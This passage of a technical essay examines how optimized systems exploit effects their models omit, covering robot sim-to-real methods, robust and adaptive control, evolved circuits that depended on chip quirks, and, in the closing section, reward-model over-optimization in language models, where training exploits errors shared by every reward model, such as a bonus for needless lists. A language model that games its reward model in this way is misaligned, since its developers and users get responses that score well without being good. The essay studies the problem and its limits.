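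Neither survey shows how often policies that tolerate varied parameters also tolerate effects the simulator doesn't model. The gap between simulated and real performance is a poor measure of this, because randomization often makes a policy more cautious, which lowers its score in simulation and narrows the gap even if the real robot does no better.

### How engineers use it now

Recent projects openly use modeled parameters as substitutes for missing physics. *ArtManip* (2026) trains a robot hand to operate objects with moving parts. The simulator represents the hand's soft, grippy fingertips with a friction coefficient drawn from between 2 and 4, which the paper does not present as a measured value. For the objects' joints, the team trained policies under several settings of damping and stiffness, kept the settings whose policies could move the real joint, and built the random ranges around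 them. Because the team chose these settings by testing on the real joint, the values may partly make up for effects that the model leaves out. The team does not assume that the true values lie inside the ranges, whereas the theorem by Chen and colleagues requires one of the simulators to match the real system.

*Ego2Real* (2026) fits its simulated hands to the real ones, then draws a random command delay and a random offset for each hand in every trial, partly to represent any mismatch left by the fitting. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a mobile robot for kitchen tasks, relies more on broad variation, changing the camera, lighting, kitchen, objects and robot.

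Randomization can still miss a large loophole. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes a setup for robot grippers that varied the masses of objects and added noise to the observations. An earlier version gave the gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100 in every trial. Any grasp that pressed on an object at all held it in place, so policies learned grasps that would be implausible on a real robot. Varying the masses did not remove these grasps. Lowering the friction did, but it made the task harder to learn, and the team settled on 2 because training was unstable at 1.5 and below. Friction was a modeled parameter, and the loophole stayed open because nobody had varied it.

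### Learning the missing physics from recordings

Engineers can also record the real robot and train a network to learn what the simulator gets wrong. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators assume that a motor delivers the requested torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command, while real motors lag, have slack and respond differently depending on what they did before. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues trained a network on recordings of a four-legged robot's joints to predict the torque its motors actually produce, then used the network in the simulator in place of an idealized motor.

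A residual model applies the same idea to the whole simulator. It keeps the existing equations and adds a learned correction $r$:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; \xi) + r(s_t, a_t)$$

Engineers train $r$ on the differences between what the simulator predicted and what the robot did. Aljalbout and colleagues list corrections for friction and flexibility in a mechanism, air forces on a fast drone, and the behavior of a soft pneumatic arm. This method offers a way around the first premise, because the recordings can bring part of $z$ into the model even when nobody has identified the missing effect.

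The correction can learn only what the recordings contain, though. Suppose engineers record the robot leg while it walks gently, and the cable never bends by more than 60 degrees. The knee gets 81% of the motor's pull at that angle, but only 66% in the deep crouch. The recordings can't show how a network should extrapolate to the crouch. One that continues the trend from 30 to 60 degrees in a straight line would predict 63%, which is close. One that levels off at the edge of its data would predict 81%, and a policy trained with it could still settle on the deep crouch.

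Sensors are another limit because, as Gao and colleagues point out, engineers cannot tell apart physical parameters that produce the same recorded movements. A fitted model may then match every recording with the wrong parameter values and fail when the robot does something new.

A more modest option is to fit the random ranges to recordings. Aljalbout and colleagues write that this can compensate for unmodeled effects, and the leg example suggests how. No single value of joint friction fits every posture, so a fitted range has to be wide enough to include a reasonable value for each one, but every simulated trial still uses only one value from that range.

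### How much the recordings help

Gao and colleagues report some measured gains from randomization. Lin and colleagues recorded less than four minutes of a humanoid's arm and hand movements and compared them with the movements of simulated robots that had different dynamics. Eight of the ten policies trained with the best match could grasp a real object, while none of those trained with the worst match could. This shows the value of choosing good parameters, but it is little evidence about missing physics, because the simulator still used simple shapes to approximate contact between hand and object.

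In another experiment, a robot learned to open a cabinet. Policies trained on an exact digital copy succeeded every time in simulation but only 25% of the time in reality. Stronger randomization raised the real-world success rate to 55%, and training on "digital cousins" raised it to 90%. Digital cousins are similar but not identical cabinets that a program assembles to resemble a photograph. They differ from one another in many ways at once, including some nobody would think to list as a parameter. But they all share one physics engine, so this variety helps more with unfamiliar shapes than with forces the engine leaves out.

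*World Translation*, from July 2026, compares learned corrections with randomization on a real robot. A four-legged Go2 robot carried a box with a loose 5 kg ball in it and had to follow a series of turning commands. The robot can't sense where the ball is, so the same movement can have different results. Models that rely on past observations tend to predict an average of the possible outcomes. *World Translation* instead runs a simulator that also contains a ball. One network takes each simulated step, including its outcome, and extracts a code for the hidden influence on that step. A second network converts this code into its real-world counterpart, which the method uses to correct the simulated robot's state before the next step.

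With 20 minutes of recordings, the method reduced the average turning error from 0.25 radians per second for the original policy to 0.18. Randomizing mass, friction and motor strength raised it to 0.33. The randomized policy used the least power, which the paper attributes to overly cautious movement. These results come from one task on one robot, and the randomized policy had no real data to learn from. The paper's other tests used a second simulator as the "real" world, with different values for quantities such as mass and stiffness, so they mostly measure how well the method corrects wrong parameters.

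*World Translation* also states that its method cannot recover an effect that is entirely absent from the simulator. If the simulated robot carried no ball, nothing in its movements would correspond to the real ball, so the method would have nothing to convert. The method can correct an unmodeled difference between simulation and reality if the difference is constant, such as a motor that is always weaker than the model assumes. But the simulator must include at least a rough version of any hidden influence that changes from moment to moment.

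Learned corrections can also introduce new artifacts. In simulated tests with the loose ball, a standard residual model sometimes put the robot into physically impossible contacts, and its predictions soon diverged. If all the recordings come from one robot, that robot's peculiarities become part of the model and stay the same in every training trial. A policy can then come to depend on them, much as Thompson's circuit depended on its chip.

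## Covering unnamed effects by bounding their size

A learned correction can capture a missing effect only if the recordings contain it. Control engineers have an older method that doesn't require them to identify the effect. They assume the real system differs from the model by at most a certain amount and design a controller that works for every system within that distance. When this succeeds, they have covered part of $z$ without adding a variable for it, which is a serious objection to the claim that only modeled effects can be covered.

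### Unknown values and unknown form

In control engineering, parametric uncertainty means that a model's equations have the right form but some coefficients, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, are uncertain. Domain randomization targets this kind of error. Unmodeled dynamics are behaviors missing from the equations, such as a cable stretching and springing back. For robots, Aljalbout and colleagues similarly list wrong parameter values separately from effects such as wear and heat.

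### The small-gain condition

Let $G_0$ be the model and $G$ the true plant. Each describes how strongly the plant responds to a sine wave of each frequency, and how far the response lags behind. Engineers can write the true plant as

$$G = G_0\,(1 + W\Delta)$$

$W$ is the largest error they allow for, as a fraction of the model's response, and it can vary with frequency. $\Delta$ is the unknown part. It can be any stable system with a gain of at most 1, so it can stand for cable friction, a warm motor or something nobody has thought of.

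The gain of a system is the most it can amplify any signal. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, define its square as the largest possible ratio of output energy to input energy:

$$\|\Delta\|_\infty^2 = \sup_{w \neq 0} \frac{\sum_k \|y_k\|^2}{\sum_k \|w_k\|^2}$$

Here $w_k$ is the input at step $k$ and $y_k$ is the output.

Now connect a controller $C$ that works on the model. The loop's response is $L = G_0 C$, and the closed-loop response is $T = L/(1+L)$, which describes how strongly the whole loop passes a command on to the output. A loop is on the edge of instability when 1 plus its loop response equals zero at some frequency. For the true plant, this quantity is

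$$1 + L(1 + W\Delta) = (1 + L)(1 + TW\Delta)$$

The first factor is never zero because the controller stabilizes the model. The second factor can't be zero if $|TW\Delta|$ stays below 1. Since $\Delta$ has a gain of at most 1, it is enough to meet the small-gain condition, which requires $|WT|$ to stay below 1 at every frequency.

Suppose $|T|$ peaks at 1.25 and $|W|$ is 0.6 at that frequency, so their product is 0.75. A disturbance that passes through the unknown part and around the loop comes back at no more than 75% of its size, so it dies out. If $|W|$ is 0.9, the product is 1.125 and stability is no longer guaranteed. The real plant may still be stable, but the permitted set now includes some $\Delta$ that makes the loop unstable.

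The small-gain condition can cover the robot leg's cable even though it has no term for cables. In the deep crouch, the knee gets 66% of the modeled pull, an error of 34%. When the leg's weight drags the cable back toward the motor, friction reverses direction, and the tension can be 52% higher at the knee than at the motor. A bound of 0.6 includes both cases. However, the condition guarantees only stability, so the leg may still jump lower than it did in simulation.

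The protection also makes the controller slower. Most models become unreliable at high frequencies, where the error can be larger than the model's response. If $|W|$ is 2 at some frequency, $|T|$ must be below 0.5 there, so the controller cannot follow fast commands closely.

### Adaptive controllers and a neglected lag

In the late 1970s, control theorists proved that several adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while running, remain stable even if the plant's coefficients are unknown. The proofs assumed that engineers knew how steeply the plant's response falls off at high frequencies, but even a small lag left out of the model changes that slope. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that the controllers could become unstable when this assumption failed.

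Their simulated plant was

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u$$

where $u$ is the control input, $y$ is the output and $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. The controller's design assumed only the first fraction, a slow lag. The second fraction is the neglected part, whose own response dies away about 15 times as fast as the slow lag's. It oscillates very little, so an engineer might reasonably leave it out.

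The controller adjusted two gains to make the plant behave like a reference model that responds three times as fast. Rohrs and colleagues gave it the command $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$. At 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles per second, the neglected part helps bring the total lag to half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign. The gains and the output grew steadily until the loop became unstable. With the command $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$, the lag was shorter and the system settled.

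Disturbances caused a slower failure. The controller changes each gain at a rate equal to the output error multiplied by a measured signal. If the error contains $a\sin(\omega t + \varphi)$ and the signal contains $c\sin\omega t$, their product has an average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,c\cos\varphi$$

This average is usually not zero, so the gain drifts in one direction. When Rohrs and colleagues held the command constant and added a disturbance of $0.5\sin 8t$ to the output, the output seemed to settle, but one gain continued to drift until the loop failed. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect. Making the disturbance smaller only delays the failure. If half as much of it remains at the output, the loop takes about four times as long to fail.

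In this example, changing the modeled parameters cannot reveal the danger. If the plant were only the slow lag, feedback of strength $K$ would make errors die out at the rate $1 + 2K$, so stronger feedback would always look safer. Stronger feedback also looks safer in every other first-order model with a positive input coefficient, whatever its other coefficient. With the neglected part included, feedback above about $K = 17$ makes the loop unstable, and no setting of the first-order model's two coefficients produces that limit.

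The same plant is easy to handle with a bound on the error if the gains stay fixed. Leaving out the fast part causes an error of about 13% at 1 radian per second and 113% at 16.1. With the controller's initial feedback gain, $K = 0.65$, the product of this error and $|T|$ never exceeds about 0.14. The danger therefore came from letting the controller change its gains without regard to what the model had left out, not from the plant being especially hard to control.

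### Repairs and what they cost

In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing adaptive algorithms were not "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. The published version was milder and allowed the algorithms to be used where engineers could guarantee stability in another way, such as by switching to a backup controller.

In a commentary printed after the paper, Karl Johan Åström, a prominent researcher in adaptive control, disagreed with part of its explanation. He argued that a constant command contains only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. The two could drift together along a line of equally good values until they became dangerously large. A strong enough low-frequency sine wave would determine both. If the normal command lacks such a signal, engineers can add one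 or switch adaptation off, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

Both remedies have drawbacks. An added test signal disturbs the plant, and a controller with adaptation switched off cannot respond to real changes. Rohrs and colleagues also warned that, even with a good test signal, an adaptive system may tolerate only extremely small modeling errors. Filtering the output error did not help, because it only moved the dangerous frequency lower.

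A later repair by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, uses a method called projection to keep the gains inside a chosen region. While the gain is at the boundary, the system behaves like an ordinary linear one, which is much easier to analyze. The result applies to linear plants with constant coefficients whose complete state the controller can measure, and engineers must choose the region in advance. For the plant above, keeping $K$ below 17 might not be enough, because the loop driven at 16.1 radians per second became unstable while its gains were still in the range that would be safe if they were fixed.

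### Random forces

Some robot learning methods follow the same idea but rarely provide a proof. Valassakis and colleagues tested random force injection on a real seven-jointed arm. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a block to a target, or tilt a plate to slide an object to a target without letting it fall off. The table shows results for policies without memory.

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Fell off the plate |
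|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Randomized parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Each success rate is based on 21 real trials for reaching and pushing, and on seven for sliding. The difference between random forces and randomized parameters is large for pushing, but for reaching it could be partly due to chance. On the sliding task, random forces produced the only success, but also a more aggressive policy that dropped the object in more than half of the trials. Tuning the random forces took a few hours, while tuning the randomized parameters took several days.

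The tuning also used some information about unmodeled effects. Before training, the team ran a simple fixed policy on the real arm and adjusted the ranges until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. The real movements reflected every effect on the arm, including those the simulator lacked, so the team could choose a realistic size for the forces without knowing what caused the variation.

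But drawing forces at random is weaker than covering every force up to that size. Suppose cable friction pulls the robot's leg in one direction for 20 time steps. If training draws an independent random force at each step, equally likely to push either way, all 20 will push in that direction only about once in a million attempts. Training therefore almost never includes the steady pull, even though it lies within the bound. Holding a random force constant for a whole trial would cover steady pulls better, but not a pull that changes with the leg's posture.

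### Adversaries with limited strength

A second learner can search for harmful forces instead of leaving them to chance. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train an adversary alongside the controller. Like Cha and colleagues, they treat a modeling error as an extra force on the robot. They argue that listing every parameter that might differ is infeasible, so they let the adversary find forces that make the controller fail. If $\nu$ describes the adversary's policy, the objective is

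$$\max_\theta \min_\nu J(\theta, \nu)$$

The algorithm improves the controller for several rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then improves the adversary while the controller stays fixed, and repeats. The adversary pushes on both feet of a simulated two-legged walker and on the middle of a pole balanced on a cart.

The adversary can do more than random forces can, because it can respond to the robot's state. In the leg example, it could learn to press down whenever the leg crouches, which would have much the same effect as the missing cable friction. The deep crouch might then stop being the best gait, even though the simulator still has no cable.

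Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each task and compared them with controllers trained without an adversary. On four simulated tasks, adversarial training gave higher average rewards even when nothing disturbed the robot. They also report better performance when masses and friction differed from their training values. These tests support the idea that forces can stand in for parameter changes. But mass and friction are modeled parameters, so the tests provide little evidence about effects that a simulator cannot represent.

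The adversary's strength is hard to choose. The controller learns little if the adversary is too weak, and nothing useful if the adversary is strong enough to always prevent success. *LiRA* (2024), a related method, also requires engineers to specify the maximum disturbance in advance. Lee and Lee instead divide the controller's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. Pushing harder then benefits the adversary only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared disturbance.

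Lee and Lee compared their method with other training methods, including domain randomization, on two simulated balancing tasks. With two linked poles, theirs performed best at every force level, including one outside the training range. It was also best in eight of nine combinations of changed masses, although the adversary it trained against had applied only forces. The advantage was less clear with a single pole. They note that their ratio resembles the one in the definition of gain but carries no formal guarantee, because it measures performance against one trained adversary rather than the worst possible disturbance.

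Training against one adversary can even make a robot depend on that adversary's forces. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to lean against a particular wind. When the wind stops, the robot keeps leaning and may become unstable. The light-seeking robot that needed its simulator's exaggerated noise failed in a similar way. The paper proposes training against several adversaries, so that no single pattern of forces is always present.

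### Correcting the motion or stopping

A robot can also check for signs of a missing effect while it runs. In *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning*, Jia, Han and colleagues (2026) compare the robot's measured motion with what its equations predict. They pass the difference through a filter that removes fast fluctuations, then add the result to the learned model's output as a correction. The correction can respond to wind, extra weight or soft ground in the same way because it doesn't identify the cause.

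They trained a four-legged robot on flat simulated ground with standard parameter randomization. Without the filter, the policy collapsed immediately on real sand and gravel, while a policy trained the same way but with the filter crossed both. The second policy could also cross real terrain with the filter's correction switched off, so the filter had apparently helped it learn a better gait during training. On a drone flying in wind that its learned model had not been trained on, the filter reduced average tracking error by 30% compared with that model alone.

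These are useful gains over randomization alone, but they require the effect to show up in the measured motion and change slowly enough to pass the filter. The robot also needs spare torque. In the deep crouch, the leg's motor would have to pull about 1.5 times as hard to make up for the cable friction. If the gait already uses the motor's full torque, the robot can't compensate even with a perfect estimate of the loss.

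As a last resort, the robot can stop. The method by Goel and colleagues stops it when its policy disagrees with any of a set of validators, which are other policies that fit the training data. Few validators are needed. Suppose the expert's policy and $K$ validators were drawn at random from the same pool. By symmetry, the chance that the expert's policy would be the first to disagree with the robot's is at most $1/(K+1)$, or 5% with 19 validators. An argument from game theory shows that engineers can choose validators at random in a way that gives similar protection whichever policy in the pool is the expert's.

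This works only if the change in dynamics leads to states where the policies disagree. If the leg slips in a familiar-looking posture and every validator outputs the same push, the robot carries on. The guarantee also counts only costs incurred before the robot stops. That suits an arm that can safely freeze, but a walking robot may fall if it stops mid-stride, and a drone will fall if it stops its motors.

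### Where an effect enters and how large it is

None of these methods requires naming the missing effect, but each requires some other information about it. The small-gain condition requires knowing where $\Delta$ enters the loop and a limit on its size. An adversary must be given points to push on and a maximum force, and pushing on the feet is the wrong choice if the real problem is a faulty sensor. The filter and the validators work without a size limit, but only if the effect produces a sign they can detect.

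These methods probably would not have excluded Layzell's circuits that apparently amplified radio signals, although in principle even a tiny bound might have worked. The set of all disturbances up to a certain size includes the case of zero disturbance, and a circuit that only amplifies an outside signal has nothing to output when that signal is absent. A design process that judged circuits by their worst score over this set would have rejected such a circuit.

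Layzell, however, was testing on hardware, where adding a disturbance is much easier than removing one. A metal enclosure around the board could have blocked most radio signals, whatever their source, but he would have needed a reason to build it. To inject random interference, he would have had to choose where to inject it and how strong to make it. The signal apparently came through an open switch, which an engineer would normally treat as no connection.

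The size of the bound would have been just as hard to set, because the small-gain condition applies to a loop whose response the engineers know, and an evolutionary search changes the circuit in every generation. Since amplifiers scored higher under Layzell's scoring, interference too weak to matter in one generation could become a usable signal in a later one.

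## Testing on many real devices instead of many simulated ones

All of Layzell's candidates ran on the same board in the same room, so anything peculiar to that board or room was present in every trial. An engineer who tests on hardware can change this by running each candidate on several boards or chips, even without knowing what a circuit relies on.

Replacing one simulated chip with another changes only the quantities in $\xi$, but replacing one real chip with another also changes many others. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues point out in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* that parasitic effects differ even between chips from the same fabrication lot. Engineers can identify individual chips by such differences using physical unclonable functions, which are circuits whose output depends on small manufacturing variations.

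If each candidate runs on $n$ devices, its score is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i, z_i)$$

where $z_i$ is everything about device $i$ and its surroundings that the model leaves out. In domain randomization, $z$ is missing from every term. On a single chip in constant conditions, it is the same in every term. Here it changes from one term to the next, so the argument's second premise, that an unmodeled effect never varies, fails for every effect that differs between the devices. Selection then penalizes designs that need one chip's peculiarities. Nobody could have put the tone discriminator's hidden timing mechanism into a simulator and randomized it, but a second chip would probably have had a slightly different version of it.

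### Five chips at the edges of an envelope

Thompson tried this with the tone discriminator in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), and Gordon and Bentley summarize the experiment in *On Evolvable Hardware*. He first specified an operational envelope, the set of conditions in which the circuit had to work. It covered temperature, power supply, fabrication variations, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and the circuit's position on the chip. He then evolved the final population from the original experiment further on five FPGAs, which he kept at the limits of the envelope.

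Temperature and supply voltage are parameters that an engineer can set to a number, while "fabrication variations" covers whatever differs between one chip and the next. Thompson didn't have to know what those differences were, only that they existed.

Gordon and Bentley report that some robustness evolved in "four out of five cases". They do not define a case, either there or in a later chapter, *Evolving Hardware*, which repeats the figure. They describe one population and five chips, so a case was most likely a chip, which would mean the circuit fell short on one of the chips it had evolved on. If a case was instead a separate evolutionary run, the figure would be better evidence that the method works repeatedly, though four successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Either way, the figure does not show how the circuit would have done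 on a sixth chip.

Five chips are also a small sample. Suppose a circuit exploits a feature that nine chips in ten have. The chance that all five test chips have it is 59%, and it would take 29 chips to bring that chance below 5%. Five chips from one batch would be an even weaker test, because they are more alike. The search may also have covered few operating conditions. Seven factors with a high and a low setting each make 128 combinations, and if every chip stayed at one combination, the search covered only five. A circuit might pass all five and still fail on a hot chip with a low supply voltage. Gordon and Bentley note that nothing guaranteed that the circuits would work in the rest of the operating envelope.

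*Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) presents a strategy for tailoring robustness to the task, the circuit and the medium. Digital design rules, by contrast, impose much the same safeguards on every circuit, whether or not it needs them.

### A clock that the circuit could ignore

In a follow-up, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), Thompson and Layzell again tested candidates across the operational envelope, but this time gave them a 6 MHz clock signal that they could use or ignore. Gordon and Bentley report that the evolved circuit used the clock, and that a digital simulation of it in PSPICE behaved exactly like the real circuit. The simulated version of the original discriminator had never worked.

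We would expect this result if variety among the chips steers the search away from device-specific effects. Stray charge and exact delays differ from chip to chip and change with temperature, but each cell's logical function stays the same because the manufacturer guarantees it over a wide range of conditions. Digital behavior was therefore probably the most dependable thing the five chips had in common, which would help explain why a search for circuits that work on all of them arrived at it even though Thompson and Layzell did not require it.

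The clock makes the result hard to interpret, however, because it changed the task as well as the tests.

| Experiment | Clock offered | Conditions deliberately varied | Did a digital simulation match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original discriminator | No | No | No |
| Five chips, 1998 | No | Yes | Gordon and Bentley report no simulation |
| Follow-up, 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A 6 MHz clock ticks 300 times during each pulse of the 10 kHz tone and 3,000 times during each pulse of the 1 kHz tone. A circuit with this clock can time a pulse by ordinary logic, and might well do so even on a single chip at a constant temperature. Providing the clock under those conditions would separate the two explanations. If the resulting circuit also matched its simulation, the clock would be the main explanation.

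Testing on varied chips and adding a clock may also have worked together. Varied chips make timing by stray charge unreliable, and the clock supplies a time reference that does not depend on the chip. However, the 1998 circuits apparently gained some robustness without a clock.

The circuit matched a digital simulation but was still unconventional. Its simulated waveforms were full of transient signals, and Miller and Hartmann note in *Untidy Evolution* that Thompson's robust clocked circuits exploited glitches, brief false pulses that human designers avoid. Thompson hypothesized that evolution can find circuits that obey digital logic but lie outside the range that human designers search.

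### Scoring candidates in simulation and on hardware

A simulator can serve as one of the test devices. It omits every unmodeled effect, so it provides the coupling-free trial that someone had to arrange in the earlier worked example. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) used this idea at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*. In their combined version, every candidate runs both in simulation and on the chip, and its score is the average of the two results. In the complementary version, each candidate runs in one or the other at random, so a family of similar designs has to do well in both over the generations.

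The researchers tested the method by evolving an AND gate, whose output should be high only if both inputs are high, on a chip of programmable transistors. Each run had 30 candidates and lasted 30 generations. After about 20 runs in simulation alone, they examined two of the best circuits and found that the one with the higher score failed on the chip, while the other worked. About 20 runs on the chip alone produced at least one circuit that worked there but failed in simulation. They then did five runs of each version that mixed simulation with the chip, and the best six circuits of the last generation behaved similarly in simulation and on the chip. They do not say how many circuits from the unmixed runs failed to transfer, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

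Stoica and colleagues write that evolution eliminates solutions based on hardware properties outside the model. That is true only if failing in simulation lowers a design's score enough. In the earlier example, the exploiting design would score 0.95 on hardware and 0.60 in simulation, for an average of 0.775, which still beats the non-exploiting design's 0.75. Giving the simulation 60% of the weight would lower the exploiting design's score to 0.74, which is below 0.75. Scoring each design by the lower of its two results would also work. A logic gate that fails outright in simulation loses far more than the 0.35 lost in this example, which may be why a plain average was enough for Stoica and colleagues.

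The penalty also applies to good circuits, so a mixed search would probably have discarded the tone discriminator. A circuit may also do badly in simulation because of the simulator's limitations. For example, the simulator may fail to converge on a solution or may require the chip's initial charge as an input.

The same two tests can be used to favor designs that rely on unmodeled effects. Stoica and colleagues call this mismatching evolution, and one of their scores was the hardware result divided by the simulation result. The exploiting design scores about 1.58 and the honest design scores 1. In preliminary experiments, the search produced circuits that worked on the chip but not in simulation. However, a design can get a high ratio without exploiting anything useful. One that scores 0.75 on hardware and 0.30 in simulation gets 2.5, even if the simulator merely models it badly.

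Engineers could also use the comparison for diagnosis. A large difference between a finished circuit's two scores is a sign that the circuit relies on something the model lacks, even if nobody can name it.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory group later extended the method to mixtures of software models, such as models of several fabrication processes. This version needs no programmable chip, but it has the same limit as domain randomization.

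### What all the devices share

If Layzell had tested circuits on a hundred boards in his laboratory, each board would have acted as a slightly different aerial, and circuits tuned to one board's tracks might have lost to other circuits. But the radio signals from the nearby computers would still have been present in every test. Moving the equipment to another British laboratory would probably have changed those signals, but not the 50 Hz mains hum.

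Devices can also share a flaw in the test procedure. On hardware, each candidate circuit runs on a chip that the previous one has just used, and Stoica and colleagues warn that the previous circuit may leave charge behind. They found that some circuits looked good in rapid sequential tests but did worse when tested alone. Adding chips would not expose this problem if every chip went through candidates at the same speed.

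Stoica and colleagues met a related problem in simulation. They evolved a NAND gate using inputs that changed within microseconds. It worked at that speed but gave wrong outputs when the inputs changed over seconds. Some of their fast circuits worked only because the inputs switched before charge could drain away. The simulator modeled this effect, but the tests were too short to reveal it, so lengthening them solved the problem.

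All five of Thompson's chips had the same basic design, so a circuit could have come to depend on a feature common to the whole family. That dependence is harmless if the engineer will only ever use that family, a restriction she specifies in the operational envelope.

Test conditions also have to keep varying for as long as the search runs. In an experiment that Gordon and Bentley describe, Stoica's group took circuits that worked perfectly under standard conditions and evolved them again at extreme temperatures, with 50 circuits over 200 generations. The circuits recovered at the new temperature but often did worse under standard conditions, which the tests no longer included. Tech Briefs describes using separate circuits for different temperatures. An AND gate evolved for 27°C gave a growing false response as the temperature rose to 180°C, so the engineers evolved another gate for 180°C.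 A set of such circuits could cover a wide temperature range if the system switches to the right one.

Yet evolved circuits can tolerate changes in conditions that stayed fixed during evolution. The group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory evolved a gate in simulation at one temperature and the nominal supply voltages, and it later passed tests at −20°C and 200°C and with the voltage 10% above or below nominal. The group had let input signals connect only to the transistors' control terminals, a restriction borrowed from ordinary design practice, which may have helped. They still advise against assuming anything about how an evolved circuit behaves outside the tested conditions.

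### Expected and unexpected problems

Miller and Hartmann distinguish robustness, which deals mainly with problems that designers expect, from fault tolerance, which deals mainly with problems they do not expect. Designers who specify a range of temperatures and voltages are planning for robustness. Testing on different chips goes somewhat further, because designers expect chips to differ but cannot predict every difference.

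A search may also produce some fault tolerance even when its scoring doesn't test for it. Thompson argued that evolution favors designs whose mutated versions still score well, since a design's offspring are mostly mutated copies of it. If a hardware fault has the same effect as a mutation, the design should tolerate it too. He had evolved a robot controller that stored its rules in a memory chip, where a stuck bit acts much like a mutated one. The controller tolerated most such faults. But Gordon and Bentley note that he had no comparable controllers made by other means, so he could not show that evolution caused the tolerance.

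Miller and Hartmann looked for a similar effect in simulation. Their gates are noisy versions of a multiplexer, which passes on input $a$ or input $b$ depending on a control input $c$:

$$y = a(1-c) + bc + mr$$

Here $r$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $m$ sets the strength of the noise. They evolved circuits that multiply two 2-bit numbers and scored each one over 15 fresh sets of random values. Then they forced gates to a constant output of 1, a fault that had never occurred during evolution. Large circuits evolved with noise lost accuracy more gradually than large circuits evolved without it. There was no clear trend among small circuits. Circuits evolved with the faults present tolerated them better, but evolving them required more computation. So evolving circuits with noise gave some protection against a fault they had not encountered, but less than evolving them with that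 fault.

In another experiment, they drew each gate's $r$ once and kept it for the whole run, as if every gate had a permanent manufacturing defect. They also rewarded small circuits. The smallest known noise-free circuit for this multiplication used seven gates, but as $m$ increased, a growing share of the evolved circuits used six. These circuits must have relied on their gates' particular defects, because with $r$ set to zero they would be ordinary digital circuits with one gate too few.

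## Learned reward models and the errors that all variants share

A search can exploit fixed defects in its scoring, much as Miller and Hartmann's search exploited fixed defects in its gates. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good story, so developers of language models train a second network, the reward model, on human judgments and use its output as the score.

### From comparisons to a score

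People read a prompt and two responses, and pick the response they prefer. Developers then take an existing language model, change it to output a single number $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and train it on these choices. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

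A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The simplest way to use the finished reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model, usually with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model.

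Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimization continues. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models. When they optimized against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimization. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain in gold score followed

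$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, so by this formula optimization has undone all its benefit by four times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

Ordinary random error does not explain the fall. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each extra point of proxy score then corresponds to an average gain of 0.86 points in true quality. The noise makes the gain smaller but never reverses it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that either the noise was of another kind or something else was wrong with the proxies. One possible cause is that the proxies rewarded a feature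 that accompanies quality in ordinary responses but not in extreme ones.

### What developers vary and what stays the same

Developers can train several reward models with different random seeds (which set the initial values of new weights), data orders or prompts. These choices correspond to $\xi$. Whatever the models share, such as raters, comparisons or a pretrained network, corresponds to $z$. If the raters had no time to check facts, every model is trained on unchecked ratings, whatever its seed.

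An undeserved bonus that appears in every variant of the reward model behaves like a simulator artifact, because the search can exploit it in training but people reading the responses will not award it. All four premises of the argument can therefore apply.

### Five models with one error in common

Suppose five reward models each score a response at its true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4. All five also add 0.5 if the response has a feature that people do not value, such as a needless list. Averaging the five scores cuts the standard deviation of the independent error to $0.4/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.18$ but leaves the shared 0.5 bonus unchanged.

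Taking the lowest of the five scores does not remove the feature's advantage. The lowest of five such errors averages −0.47, so a response with the feature scores only about 0.03 above its true quality, but a response without it scores 0.47 below. The feature still adds 0.5 to the score, and only the difference between responses affects which one wins. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models also fails, because they disagree equally about both responses.

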